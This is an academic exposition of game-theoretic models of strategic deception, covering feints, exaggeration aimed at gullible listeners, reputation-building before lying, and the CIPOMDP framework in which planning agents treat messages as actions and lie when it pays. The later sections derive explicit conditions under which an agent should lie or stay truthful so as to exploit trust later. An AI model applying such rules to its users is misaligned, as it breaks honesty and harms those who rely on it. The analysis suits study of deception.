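In the second row of the table, a known rival keeps fooling people, which the baseline model could not explain. If $s$ is zero and most listeners are gullible, the rival lies every time. Strategic listeners know this and always find the gold, but the rival still lies because it fools gullible listeners more often than it loses to strategic ones. Adding a few honest speakers hurts the strategic listeners, who can no longer be sure that the opposite of what they hear is true.

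A rival that could tell the two kinds of listener apart would gain a lot. With $s = 0.2$ and $g = 0.6$, it could lie to every gullible listener and win. Strategic listeners who knew that the rival had recognized them would limit its average payoff against them to 0.5. Its overall average payoff would rise from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

### Lying about an attack

A speaker can also lie about what it plans to do. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies could attack at Calais or in Normandy, and the Germans had to decide which to defend. Both sides knew that an undefended Calais was a better target than an undefended Normandy. The table gives illustrative payoffs for the Allies. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain.

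| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 0 | 1.2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | 0 |

If both sides are strategic and know it, the Allies should attack Normandy about 55% of the time and Calais the rest, for an average payoff of about 0.55. Letting them announce a target first makes no difference, because the Germans would ignore the announcement.

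The Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. The Germans put too much of their defense there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford admits that the history was much more complex, but the example raises two puzzles. First, why did the Germans respond to a signal that their enemy could easily fake? Second, if the Allies expected the trick to work, why didn't they pretend to aim for Normandy and attack Calais, the better target?

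Crawford's answer is to mix sophisticated players with others who reason mechanically. A mechanical attacker has a fixed idea of how the defender will respond. An attacker who expects the defender to believe his message says "Normandy", while one who expects the defender to invert it says "Calais". Both attack Calais, the more valuable target, because they are confident that the defender will be in the wrong place. Mechanical defenders either believe every message or invert it. Sophisticated players know how common each type is and choose the best response to the whole population, including one another.

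Suppose 40% of attackers are mechanical liars, 40% are mechanical truth-tellers and 20% are sophisticated. Among defenders, 50% are believers, 30% are inverters and 20% are sophisticated. A sophisticated defender that hears "Normandy" may be facing a mechanical liar, who will attack Calais. If it hears "Calais", it may be facing a mechanical truth-teller, who will also attack Calais. In both cases there are at least twice as many mechanical attackers as sophisticated ones, so it should defend Calais whatever it hears. The sophisticated attacker can work this out and has four options:

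| Message | Target | Defenders in the wrong place | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Calais" | Normandy | believers and sophisticated | 0.70 |
| "Normandy" | Calais | believers | 0.60 |
| "Normandy" | Normandy | inverters and sophisticated | 0.50 |
| "Calais" | Calais | inverters | 0.36 |

The sophisticated attacker does best by doing what the Allies did, which was to feint at Calais and attack Normandy. Defenders who believe the lie go to Calais, and sophisticated defenders go there anyway because most attackers choose it. The sophisticated attacker beats the sophisticated defender by hiding among more predictable players, as rivals do in the two-door game when most speakers are honest.

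The sophisticated defender has not made a mistake. It loses 0.2 on average, compared with 0.68 for believers, 0.48 for inverters and about 0.55 for a defender in a world where everyone is sophisticated. Crawford writes in the abstract of his 2003 article that rational players in such cases exploit the others without being fooled themselves. In his later slides, he writes that sophisticated listeners may let themselves be "deceived" (his quotation marks). By Sobel's test, the message "Calais" doesn't deceive the sophisticated defender. After hearing it, the defender gives an attack on Normandy a probability of 1/3, and the only other message would have lowered that to zero.

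This outcome depends on how common sophisticated players are. Crawford finds that if most players on both sides are sophisticated, they randomize and the messages again make no difference. At the other extreme, sophisticated defenders may be too rare to be worth fooling. If they made up 5% of defenders and inverters 45%, an attacker would earn 0.55 by saying "Calais" and attacking Normandy, but 0.6 by saying "Normandy" and attacking Calais.

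In the two-door game with a gullible majority and few honest speakers, strategic listeners know the rival usually lies, so they open the other door. This works well because the rival can't move the gold. But an attacker can choose its target after working out where a sophisticated defender will be, so lies about plans are harder to guard against than lies about facts.

### When gullible listeners limit a lie

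An engineer who asks a manager for a budget wants only slightly more than the project needs, unlike the rival and the attacker, who want the listener to be wrong. If a gullible manager believes a huge exaggeration, the engineer gets a bigger budget than the engineer wants. Gullible managers therefore discourage large lies, much as a cost of lying does.

Suppose a share $g$ of managers are gullible and grant whatever the engineer requests. The engineer needs $\theta$, has a bias of $b$ and doesn't know which kind of manager it faces. If requests have no upper limit, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani find an equilibrium in which the engineer asks for

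$$r = \theta + \frac{b}{g}$$

A strategic manager subtracts $b/g$ and grants $\theta$, which is $b$ less than the engineer wants. A gullible manager grants the whole request, which is $b/g - b$ more than the engineer wants. Asking for a small amount $\varepsilon$ more would improve the outcome with a strategic manager and worsen it with a gullible one. The expected gain and loss are approximately

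$$(1-g)\times 2b\,\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad g \times 2\left(\frac{b}{g}-b\right)\varepsilon$$

These are equal, so the engineer has no reason to change the request. When fewer managers are gullible, the lie has to be bigger before the damage the gullible ones do outweighs the temptation to push the other managers further. With a bias of 0.05, the engineer asks for 0.1 million too much if half the managers are gullible, and 0.5 million too much if one in ten is.

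Kartik and colleagues also consider a stock analyst who addresses the whole market and cares only about the average response. The analyst exaggerates by the same $b/g$. Sophisticated investors work out the truth, gullible ones overreact, and the average response is exactly what the analyst wants, however few gullible investors there are. Only the gullible investors lose, and their loss grows without limit as their share shrinks.

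Real requests usually have a maximum, and *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) solves the model with one. Engineers with smaller projects still add $b/g$, and strategic managers still work out exactly what those engineers need. Engineers whose needs are close to the maximum can't exaggerate by that much. If more than a quarter of managers are gullible, all engineers who need more than a certain amount ask for the maximum. With half of the managers gullible, a bias of 0.05 and a maximum of 1 million, that amount is 0.88 million. The next table applies the paper's formulas to several values of $g$. The first row is the best equilibrium without gullible managers, from the baseline model.

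| Share of gullible managers | Usual exaggeration | Gullible manager's average squared error | Strategic manager's average squared error | Engineer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none needed | – | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.025 | 0.0005 | 0.0056 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.002 | – | 0.00004 |

Ottaviani and Squintani show that both gullible and strategic managers do better as the share of gullible managers rises, because engineers exaggerate less and reveal more. Gullible managers still lose far more than strategic ones in the same population. But when half of all managers are gullible, even the gullible ones do better than strategic managers do when no managers are gullible.

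Teaching some people to be skeptical can hurt those who remain gullible. A manager who learns to discount requests benefits, but engineers then exaggerate more to the rest. When the gullible share falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the average squared error of the remaining gullible managers rises from 0.009 to 0.025. Ottaviani and Squintani would rather reduce the speaker's bias, for example by getting advice from experts with no ties to interest groups.

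Kartik and colleagues make a similar argument for laws that separate a bank's stock research from its investment business. In the baseline model, the bank would want to separate them, because its bias makes its advice less credible without misleading anyone on average. If some investors are gullible, the bank can gain by misleading them, so it may not separate the two unless the law requires it.

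The equilibrium with exaggeration isn't the only one. Ottaviani and Squintani prove that if the gullible share is small enough, all the interval equilibria of the baseline model can survive. But these equilibria require strange beliefs. A strategic manager who receives an unexpectedly low request has to conclude that the engineer needs more than usual. Ying Chen's model also has naive listeners, but it avoids such beliefs because its honest speakers use every message.

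Ottaviani and Squintani compare their predictions with an experiment by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang. When the bias was large, speakers sent the highest possible message 57% of the time, and the highest messages were less informative than the low ones. Both findings fit the model, but they fit a model with a cost of lying equally well.

### A rule for when to lie

These models suggest a rule for a speaker that expects to meet the listener only once. Let $F$ be the probability that the listener will act on the message as stated. Compared with telling the truth, a lie gains the speaker $G$ if the listener acts on it and loses the speaker $L$ if the listener does the opposite. With $c$ as the cost of lying, the lie pays if

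$$F\,G > (1-F)\,L + c$$

In the two-door game, $G$ and $L$ are both 1, so without a cost of lying the rival should lie if $F$ is above one half. With a cost of 0.3, it should lie only if $F$ is above 0.65. A speaker deciding how much to exaggerate can apply the same comparison to each further step away from the truth and stop when the next step would not raise the expected payoff.

If $F$ is low enough, the truth misleads more listeners than a lie would. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and runs into the ambush.

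The rule can mislead a speaker that treats $F$ as fixed. Suppose 60% of speakers are honest and 30% of listeners are gullible. Everyone follows the advice, so $F$ is 1 and rivals should lie. Then more rivals arrive, and the honest share falls to 40%. The newcomers see everyone following the advice and lie too, so only 40% of messages are true. Strategic listeners then start opening the other door, and $F$ drops to 0.3. A lie that looked certain to work now succeeds 30% of the time, while the truth would succeed 70%. But if all the rivals switch to the truth, strategic listeners will start following the advice again. The process can settle only where $F$ is one half, and there the rule doesn't favor either choice, because a lie and the truth are equally likely to succeed. The rule is much more reliable when most listeners are gullible, since they don't react to what speakers do.

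The rule also compares a lie only with the plain truth, although a speaker can sometimes mislead gullible listeners without lying. In an experiment by Deversi and co-authors, speakers who might be facing naive listeners could disclose a range instead of an exact value. The theory predicts that speakers will choose a range in which the value least favorable to them is the true one. An engineer who needs 0.3 million could say "between 0.3 and 0.6". A strategic manager would assume the lowest figure, while a naive one might assume the middle. Speakers in the experiment used this strategy, and it systematically misled some listeners. For a speaker that dislikes lying, a vague truth can be better than the lie that the rule recommends. Requiring speakers to be precise led them to disclose less often, but listeners understood the disclosures better, and naive listeners benefited most.

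A speaker that will meet other listeners later also has to consider how a lie affects its record. In the main version of Pei's repeated game, every speaker would gain by lying to a listener that took its words at face value, so under the rule they would all lie every time. But later listeners can see which of a speaker's earlier statements were true. In the equilibria that Pei constructs to give speakers their highest payoffs, speakers sometimes tell the truth to rebuild the reputation that their lies have used up.

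## Credibility over time: telling the truth now to lie later

When the same speaker gives advice more than once, a lie can cost it its credibility, which is the probability that the listener gives to the speaker being sincere or friendly. Write $\kappa$ for the speaker's credibility in the two-door game and, as before, $\ell$ for the probability that a rival lies. If the listener finds out afterwards where the gold was, a false message lowers credibility to zero, and a true one changes it to

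$$\kappa' = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + (1-\kappa)(1-\ell)}$$

A true message therefore builds credibility only if a rival might have lied in the same position. If $\ell$ is 0, credibility does not change, and if $\ell$ is 1, a single true message raises it to 1.

A false message damages a speaker's credibility less if speakers can make honest mistakes. Suppose every speaker sees the correct door 90% of the time and rivals name the door they think is empty. A speaker's credibility of 0.6 then falls to about 0.14 after a false message or rises to about 0.93 after a true one.

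### Two rounds with different stakes

Now suppose the pair plays the two-door game twice. The first round is worth $x_1$ and the second $x_2$. The speaker is sincere with probability 0.6, and the listener is strategic and doesn't know which type of speaker it faces. After each round, the listener learns the truth.

A rival that lies in the first round succeeds, because at least 60% of first messages are true and the listener follows them. But the lie exposes the rival, so the second round is a game against a known rival, which is worth half the stake. The total is $x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. A rival that tells the truth first earns nothing in that round, but the listener still believes it in the second, where it lies and earns $x_2$. Waiting pays if

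$$x_2 > x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_2 > 2x_1$$

| Stakes | Rivals in round one | Credibility after a true first message | Listener's average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 > 2x_1$ | tell the truth | 0.6 | $x_1 + 0.6\,x_2$ |
| $x_2 < 2x_1$ | lie | 1 | $0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2$ |

When the second round is worth more than twice the first, rivals tell the truth in the first round so that they can lie in the second. The listener knows this but follows the first message anyway, because every speaker's first message is true. That message reveals nothing about the speaker, so the listener still sees a 60% chance that the speaker is not a rival. It follows the second message too, since 60% is better than a coin toss. When the second round is worth less than twice the first, the listener follows a first message that is true only 60% of the time, but afterwards it knows the speaker's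 type.

A rival will answer the first question truthfully unless it is worth more than half as much as the second, so a listener can't identify a rival by starting with a trivial question.

If sincere speakers are a minority, rivals have to earn the listener's trust before they can exploit it. Suppose 40% of speakers are sincere, $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 4. If every rival told the truth first, credibility would stay at 0.4, too low to make a later lie profitable. In equilibrium, a third of rivals lie at once and the rest tell the truth, which raises a truthful speaker's credibility to 0.5. The listener is then indifferent about following the second message and does so 75% of the time. A rival earns 1 + 2 = 3 by lying first and 0.75 × 4 = 3 by waiting. A rival whose type was known from the start would earn 2.5.

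### How long an enemy stays truthful

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) introduced the general version of this problem. A listener repeatedly decides whether to trust a speaker who may be a friend or an enemy, and can judge only by the speaker's record. An enemy has a reason to imitate a friend for a while, because being believed later is valuable. It tells the truth until it would gain more by lying now than by keeping its credibility for later rounds, and then it lies. Sobel uses the theory to explain why long-term relationships can work without binding contracts.

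The two-door game shows how the timing depends on the stakes. With a 60% share of sincere speakers and any number of rounds, a rival that tells its first lie in round $t$ earns

$$V_t = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_{t+1} + x_{t+2} + \dots + x_n\right)$$

Postponing the lie by one round changes this total by $\tfrac{1}{2}x_{t+1} - x_t$. If all rounds are worth the same, the rival should lie immediately, because it earns nothing in each truthful round but would earn half the stake if it were already known to be a rival. In a game with three rounds worth 1 dollar and then three worth 10, lying in the first round earns 17 dollars and waiting for the fourth earns 20. Waiting longer earns less, with only 15 dollars for lying in the fifth round.

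In this game, a listener that controls the stakes can limit the damage from lies by starting small, but only if it then raises the stakes gradually. If the stakes rise through 1, 1.8, 3.2, 5.8 and 10, no round is worth twice the one before, so rivals lie in the first round, where the damage is smallest. If the stakes jump straight from 1 to 10, rivals wait to lie until the round worth 10.

Harsher punishment makes rivals wait longer before lying. If the listener could refuse to deal with an exposed rival, leaving it with nothing in the second of two rounds, the rival would wait whenever $x_2$ was greater than $x_1$. Fewer rivals would lie early, but more would still be credible when the stakes were high.

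### A reputation that survives lies

In these games, one lie destroys a speaker's reputation because sincere speakers never lie. Pei studies a population in which everybody lies sometimes, so a lie damages the speaker's reputation without destroying it. Speakers differ in how much they dislike lying, and each speaker's level of dislike never changes and is known only to that speaker.

Imagine a broker who recommends a different stock every day to a different client. The stock is good with probability $p = 0.3$, independently of earlier days, and only the broker knows whether it is. A client gains 1 by buying a good stock and loses 1 by buying a bad one, so without advice nobody buys. The broker earns 1 from every sale and loses $c$ whenever his recommendation is false. Each client sees every earlier recommendation and how the stock turned out. The broker is very patient, meaning he cares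 about his average payoff over a long career.

If clients know the broker's cost and it is below 1, he can't average more than 0.3. Whenever clients trust the word "good", he must sometimes admit that a bad stock is bad, because otherwise his praise would carry no information. Since he is willing to admit it sometimes, admitting it every time must be as profitable as any other plan. A broker who does that sells only the good stocks, which come along on 30% of days.

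He can do better if clients think that he might have a higher cost than he does. Let $\bar c$ be the highest cost that clients consider possible, and suppose that it is also below 1. When clients either trust the broker or ignore him, as they do in the equilibria that Pei constructs, the best long-run average payoff for a broker with cost $c$ approaches

$$p\left(1 + \frac{\bar c - c}{2p + \bar c\,(1-2p)}\right)$$

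For a broker who doesn't mind lying at all, this gives:

| Highest lying cost clients consider possible | Broker's best average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 |
| close to 1 | 0.60 |

The last figure is what Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor achieves by committing to a reporting rule. A long public record can therefore replace commitment almost completely, even though every broker would gain by misleading a trusting client. The formula doesn't depend on the probability clients assign to the highest cost, as long as it isn't zero and the broker is patient enough. The broker with the highest cost gains nothing from the secrecy and earns 0.3, because he has nobody more honest to imitate.

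The broker's limit on lying is also the same as the prosecutor's. While clients trust him, he can call a bad stock good just under $p/(1-p)$ of the time, or 3/7 with these numbers. Suppose each lie shrinks the gap between his reputation and a fixed floor by 5.7%, and each honest admission about a bad stock widens it by 4.3%. His reputation slowly grows if he lies about two in every five bad stocks. At three in every seven, it slowly shrinks, and clients eventually stop listening.

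A broker's reputation can recover because even the broker with the highest cost lies occasionally, so clients can't be sure that a liar has a lower cost. A broker with a low cost is certain to lie only when his reputation is close to its maximum. After lying, he tells the truth about some bad stocks until his reputation recovers.

One might expect a few very honest brokers to make this easier, as sincere speakers do for rivals in the two-door game, but they can make it harder. For the others to earn as much as the prosecutor, some ethical broker (one whose cost is above 1) must lie now and then to give them cover, even at a loss. He will do this only if the alternatives are worse. If all ethical brokers have the same cost, the arrangement works when that cost is at most 2. With several costs, the condition is

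$$\bar c\,(c^* - 1) \le 2$$

where $c^*$ is the lowest cost among ethical brokers and $\bar c$ is again the highest. If the only ethical cost is 1.5, the condition holds. If clients also consider a cost of 5 possible, it fails, because the milder ethical broker can now do better by imitating the stricter one.

### Keeping a story straight

Listeners in these models catch lies by comparing messages with the facts. An investigator often doesn't know the facts, but can ask a suspect to tell the same story twice. *Communication with forgetful liars* (Jehiel, 2021) analyzes this method, assuming that people who tell the truth remember what they said, while liars forget the content of their lies.

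In the working paper of the same name, Jehiel (2019) represents the suspect's situation by a number from 0 (full guilt) to 1 (complete innocence). The suspect reports the number twice and wants the investigator to believe that it is as high as possible. A liar remembers the truth but not his first report, so he has to guess what he said. He has little experience of being questioned, so he bases his guess on the lies that suspects in general tell. If the two reports differ in a way the investigator doesn't expect, she assumes that the number is 0.

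If nobody randomizes, a liar can be sure of repeating himself only if all liars tell the same lie. Jehiel proves that in such an equilibrium either everyone tells the truth or there is exactly one lie, which only the guiltier suspects tell. With five equally likely levels of innocence (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), there is an equilibrium in which suspects at 0 and 0.25 claim to be completely innocent. An investigator who hears "1" twice knows that the suspect is at 0, 0.25 or 1, so she settles on the average, about 0.42. Suspects at 0.5 and 0.75 do better by telling the truth. The innocent suspect is also treated as a 0.42, because his true statement matches the lie.

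With more possible levels, the single lie becomes less useful. If there are 101 equally likely levels from 0 to 1, only suspects at 0.12 or below claim complete innocence, and the claim gets them a rating of about 0.13. If it got them a much higher rating, many more suspects would make it, which would lower the investigator's estimate again. As the levels become finer, she learns almost the whole truth. With a single question she would learn nothing, just as employers learn nothing from an applicant who always wants the highest wage.

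In these equilibria nobody contradicts himself. The second question works because suspects expect to contradict themselves if they tell an unusual lie. Contradictions occur in other equilibria, where liars randomize among several lies, and they leave the liar worse off than a consistent story would.

A guilty suspect would easily remember having said "I didn't do it", so Jehiel also considers a version in which liars remember how innocent they claimed to be but forget the details. The suspect describes two details, and the investigator chooses at random which to ask for first and which to ask about again. The results are much the same. If the investigator always repeats the question about the same detail, liars can coordinate their stories better, and she may remain far from the truth even with many levels. Investigators should therefore vary their questions as well as repeat them.

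The method depends on the liar being a novice. A practiced liar who knows what he tends to say in each situation can work out his earlier lie from the facts, even if he doesn't remember it. Each guilty suspect can then tell his own lie, such as claiming $1-s$ when the truth is $s$. In that case the investigator may learn nothing from either answer.

### When the future does not discipline the speaker

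A rival in its last round has no credibility to protect, so it lies if the listener will believe it. A rival that plans only one round ahead treats every round as the last, so it lies whenever it will be believed. If the listener knows from the start that it faces a rival, the rival has no reason to be honest in earlier rounds either, and the two babble throughout, meaning that the rival's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them.

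A known last round undermines honesty less when interests conflict only partly. The engineer always wants 0.05 million more than a project needs. If the right budget comes out after each project, the manager can believe every figure until she catches an exaggeration, and ignore the engineer from then on. Exaggerating raises the engineer's payoff by 0.0025 once, but being ignored lowers it by 0.083 on each later project. The engineer is therefore better off being honest if there is at least a 3% chance of another project each time. If both know that there will be exactly two projects, the engineer will no longer be fully honest about the second. It can still be honest about the first, because after a lie they can play the babbling equilibrium on the second project, in which the manager ignores the engineer, instead of the three-interval equilibrium. That would lower the engineer's payoff by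 about 0.067.

All of this requires the listener to learn the truth eventually. If the listener in the two-round game never learned where the gold was, the rival could lie in both rounds and earn $x_1 + x_2$. Checking reduces the rival's earnings by $x_1$ or half of $x_2$, whichever is smaller. If the rival moves to a new listener who can't see his record, the effect is the same as if his messages went unchecked. Pei's broker meets each client only once, but he has a reputation to protect because every client can look up what he told the others.

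### Honest speakers who lie to protect their reputation

A concern for reputation can also make an honest speaker lie. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong, just so that her good advice will count later.

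In the model, a good adviser wants what the client wants, while a bad one always wants the client to do more of one thing, such as buying a stock. Neither is perfectly informed. Suppose an adviser's information is right three times in four, half of all advisers are good, and bad ones say "buy" whatever they see. If good advisers are honest, their credibility changes as follows:

| Advice | Stock turns out good | Stock turns out bad |
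|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | 0.5 falls to 0.43 | 0.5 falls to 0.20 |
| "Don't buy" | 0.5 rises to 1 | 0.5 rises to 1 |

A good adviser who honestly says "buy" loses credibility even if she turns out to be right, because bad advisers say "buy" more often. If she says "don't buy", she gains credibility even if she turns out to be wrong. So if the next decision matters enough, she will say "don't buy" when her information favors buying.

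Morris proves that when the second decision is sufficiently more important than the first, the client learns nothing in the first round. As good advisers avoid saying "buy", any adviser who says it looks worse and persuades the client less. Bad advisers then have less reason to say it too. In the end the advice no longer depends on what the adviser knows, so good advisers can't use it to distinguish themselves from bad ones.

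The result depends on the bad adviser's bias having a known direction. Sobel's enemy wants the listener to be wrong in both states, so telling the truth never makes a friend look like an enemy, and the friend can stay honest. The same is true in the two-door game. The result also requires that advisers can be mistaken and can't later prove what they saw. Otherwise, the client could treat any false report as proof of bad intentions, and concern for reputation could keep both types honest. An adviser who dislikes lying for its own sake is also more likely to stay honest.

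Keeping a record of past advice therefore makes bad advisers more careful and helps the client identify them, but it may also lead good advisers to distort their reports. When concern for the second decision would make the first round's advice worthless, the client would do better to hand that decision to someone who has the same goals but can't see what happened in the first round. Good advisers would then have no reason to distort their first report.

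## Planning with messages as actions

In the models so far, a theorist works out when a lie benefits the liar, usually after assuming that the agents know how common each type is. A bargaining program has to work this out from its own observations while also deciding what else to do. The communicative interactive POMDP, or CIPOMDP, is a planning model for such a program. *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions* (Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari, 2019) introduced it in three pages, and Gmytrasiewicz gave the full version in the 2020 paper that describes Joe and the hotel guest. In earlier planning models for teams, agents reported their latest observations, so no agent had to consider whether a report was sincere. Agents in a CIPOMDP choose what to say as they choose any other action, and can lie whenever it serves their goals.

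### States that include the other agent

A CIPOMDP describes a problem from one agent's point of view. Call that agent $i$ and the other agent $j$. The model has seven parts:

$$\text{CIPOMDP}_i=\langle IS_{i,l},\,A,\,M,\,\Omega_i,\,T_i,\,O_i,\,R_i\rangle$$

$A$ contains the agents' physical actions, $M$ the messages they can send, and $\Omega_i$ the observations agent $i$ can make. $T_i$ gives the probability of each next physical state, $O_i$ the probability of each observation, and $R_i$ the rewards. The reward can depend on the message $i$ sends, so a designer can penalize lying.

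The remaining part, $IS_{i,l}$, is the set of interactive states, which the model inherits from the earlier work of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi. An interactive state pairs a physical state $s$ with a type of the other agent, $\theta_j = \langle b_j, \hat\theta_j\rangle$. Here $b_j$ is $j$'s belief, and $\hat\theta_j$, called the frame, covers everything else about $j$, including its payoffs and how well it observes the world. Agent $j$'s belief may itself cover $i$'s type, which includes $i$'s belief about $j$, so the definition needs somewhere to stop. It builds up in levels from an agent that models nobody:

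$$IS_{i,0}=S,\qquad IS_{i,l}=S\times\Theta_{j,l-1},\qquad \Theta_{j,l}=\{\langle b_{j,l},\hat\theta_j\rangle : b_{j,l}\in\Delta(IS_{j,l})\}$$

$S$ is the set of physical states, $\Theta_{j,l}$ is the set of $j$'s possible types at level $l$, and $\Delta(IS_{j,l})$ is the set of probability distributions over $j$'s interactive states. The full definition also lets $i$ consider models of $j$ at every lower level, in case $j$ is less sophisticated than $i$ expects. But an agent can only model others as less sophisticated than itself.

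In the two-door game, the lowest levels look like this:

| Level | Agent | What its beliefs cover | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Listener | the doors | opens the door it hears |
| 1 | Rival speaker | the doors, and what a level-0 listener believes | names the empty door |
| 2 | Listener | the doors, what the speaker believes, and whether it is a friend or a rival | follows the message if friends are common enough |

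### Messages as statements of probability

A message in a CIPOMDP is a probability statement, such as "I believe the gold is on the left with probability 0.6". It can cover anything the agents have beliefs about, including what the other agent believes and what the speaker plans to do next. The model can therefore represent a lie about whether the speaker will attack, as well as a lie about a fact. It leaves out questions, commands and statements about the past.

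Statements about beliefs can be very informative. In a well-known puzzle that Gmytrasiewicz uses, Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday: the 15th, 16th and 19th of May, the 17th and 18th of June, the 14th and 16th of July, and the 14th, 15th and 17th of August. She then tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says that he doesn't know the date but knows that Bernard doesn't either. Bernard would know it if the day were the 18th or 19th, which each appear only once, so the month can't be May or June. Bernard says that he now knows the date, which rules out the 14th. Albert says that he now knows it too, so it must be July 16. A listener can work out the date without hearing either man mention it, by modeling what each knows about the other, but this reasoning fails if either of them is lying.

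A speaker that reports probabilities can also lie by degrees. If it believes 0.6, it can say 0.4 to point to the wrong door, or 0.9 to overstate its confidence in the right one. An agent can also say nothing, and the listener treats silence as evidence. For example, if friends always speak and rivals sometimes stay quiet, silence makes it more likely that the agent is a rival.

### Updating on what the other agent says

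At each step, both agents act and send messages at the same time. Suppose $i$ has taken action $a_i$ and sent message $m_i$. It then makes an observation $o_i$ and reads $j$'s message $m_j$. Its new belief about the physical state $s'$ and $j$'s type $\theta_j'$ is

$$b_i'(s',\theta_j') = \eta \sum_{s,\,\theta_j} b_i(s,\theta_j)\sum_{a_j}\Pr(m_j,a_j\mid\theta_j)\;T_i(s,a,s')\;O_i(s',a,o_i)\sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a,o_j)\;\tau_{\theta_j}(b_j,a_j,m_j,o_j,m_i,b_j')$$

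The constant $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $a$ is the two agents' joint action. The function $\tau$ equals 1 if an agent of $j$'s type would move from belief $b_j$ to belief $b_j'$ after observing $o_j$ and reading $m_i$, and 0 otherwise. The outer sum covers only earlier types with the same frame, because $j$'s payoffs and abilities don't change in this model.

Gmytrasiewicz identifies three factors in this update. The first is the prior, $b_i(s,\theta_j)$. The second is the speaker's sincerity, $\Pr(m_j,a_j\mid\theta_j)$, which is the probability that an agent with $j$'s beliefs and payoffs would send this message. The third is how well informed the speaker is, which depends on how closely $j$'s belief follows the physical state within $i$'s own belief. This factor has no separate term, but the last sum accounts for it by covering everything $j$ might have observed.

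Agent $i$'s own message appears only in $\tau$, because it can change $j$'s beliefs but not the physical state. To evaluate $\tau$, agent $i$ has to simulate $j$'s belief update, which includes a simulation of $i$ one level further down, and so on to level 0.

### Deriving sincerity from payoffs

Agent $i$ chooses its message and its action together. The value of its current situation satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of acting now in terms of the value of the situations that may follow:

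$$U_i(\theta_i)=\max_{(m_i,a_i)}\Big\{\sum_{is} b_i(is)\,ER_i(is,m_i,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{(m_j,o_i)}P(m_j,o_i\mid b_i,a_i)\;U_i\big(\langle b_i',\hat\theta_i\rangle\big)\Big\}$$

The first sum is the expected immediate reward, averaged over the interactive states $is$ and $j$'s possible actions. The second is the expected value of $i$'s next belief $b_i'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A program can solve the equation by value iteration, which improves an initial guess in repeated passes. Each pass multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards no larger than 100, reaching an error of at most 1 takes 73 passes by Gmytrasiewicz's formula, though each pass can be a huge computation.

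The listener reads a message one step after the speaker sends it. A lie therefore pays through the second sum, and an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to lie. In the two-door game, take one step for the speaker to talk and another for the listener to open a door. If lying costs $c$ and the listener will follow the message with probability $F$, the rival should lie when

$$\gamma\,(2F-1) > c$$

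This is the earlier rule for when to lie, with a discount. The planner also has to calculate $F$ from its beliefs about the listener. If it thinks the listener is 60% likely to take messages literally and 40% likely to ignore them and toss a coin, then $F$ is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it should lie if the cost is below 0.54.

The listener can do the same calculation from the speaker's side. It works out how much each message would be worth to a speaker with given beliefs and payoffs, then assumes that speakers tend to choose the better ones:

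$$\Pr(m_j,a_j\mid\theta_j)=\frac{\exp[\lambda\,U_j(m_j,a_j)]}{\sum_{m,a}\exp[\lambda\,U_j(m,a)]}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures how reliably the speaker picks the best option. At zero it chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it almost always picks the best. This is the sincerity term from the belief update, so a listener doesn't have to assume that a speaker is honest or dishonest. For a speaker that expects the listener to open whichever door it names, and ignoring the discount, the formula gives these probabilities of telling the truth:

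| $\lambda$ | Friend | Rival | Rival with a lying cost of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

If 70% of speakers are friends, the rest are rivals with no lying cost, and $\lambda$ is 3, then the named door holds the gold with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.68. A level-2 listener should therefore follow the message.

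### Literal speakers and listeners

At level 0, an agent has no model of anyone, so the update above can't tell it what to do with a message. Gmytrasiewicz proposes two simple rules for these agents. A literal speaker stays silent with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise announces what it believes, addressing no one in particular. A literal listener with belief $b$ averages an incoming message $m$ into it:

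$$b' = (1-\beta)\,b+\beta\,m$$

The weight $\beta$, from 0 to 1, measures how gullible the listener is. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could rise with experience if talking or listening has brought rewards, but the paper doesn't specify how.

This averaging can move a belief in the opposite direction from Bayes' rule. Suppose a listener is 90% sure that the gold is on the left, and an honest speaker with independent evidence says 60%. By Bayes' rule, the speaker's report is further evidence for the left and raises the listener's belief to 93%. A literal listener with $\beta = 0.5$ lowers its belief to 75%.

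The weight also determines whether a lie works. Suppose the listener gives the true door a probability $b$ and the rival claims to be certain that the gold is behind the other one. The listener's belief in the true door falls to $(1-\beta)b$, which is below one half if

$$\beta > 1-\frac{1}{2b}$$

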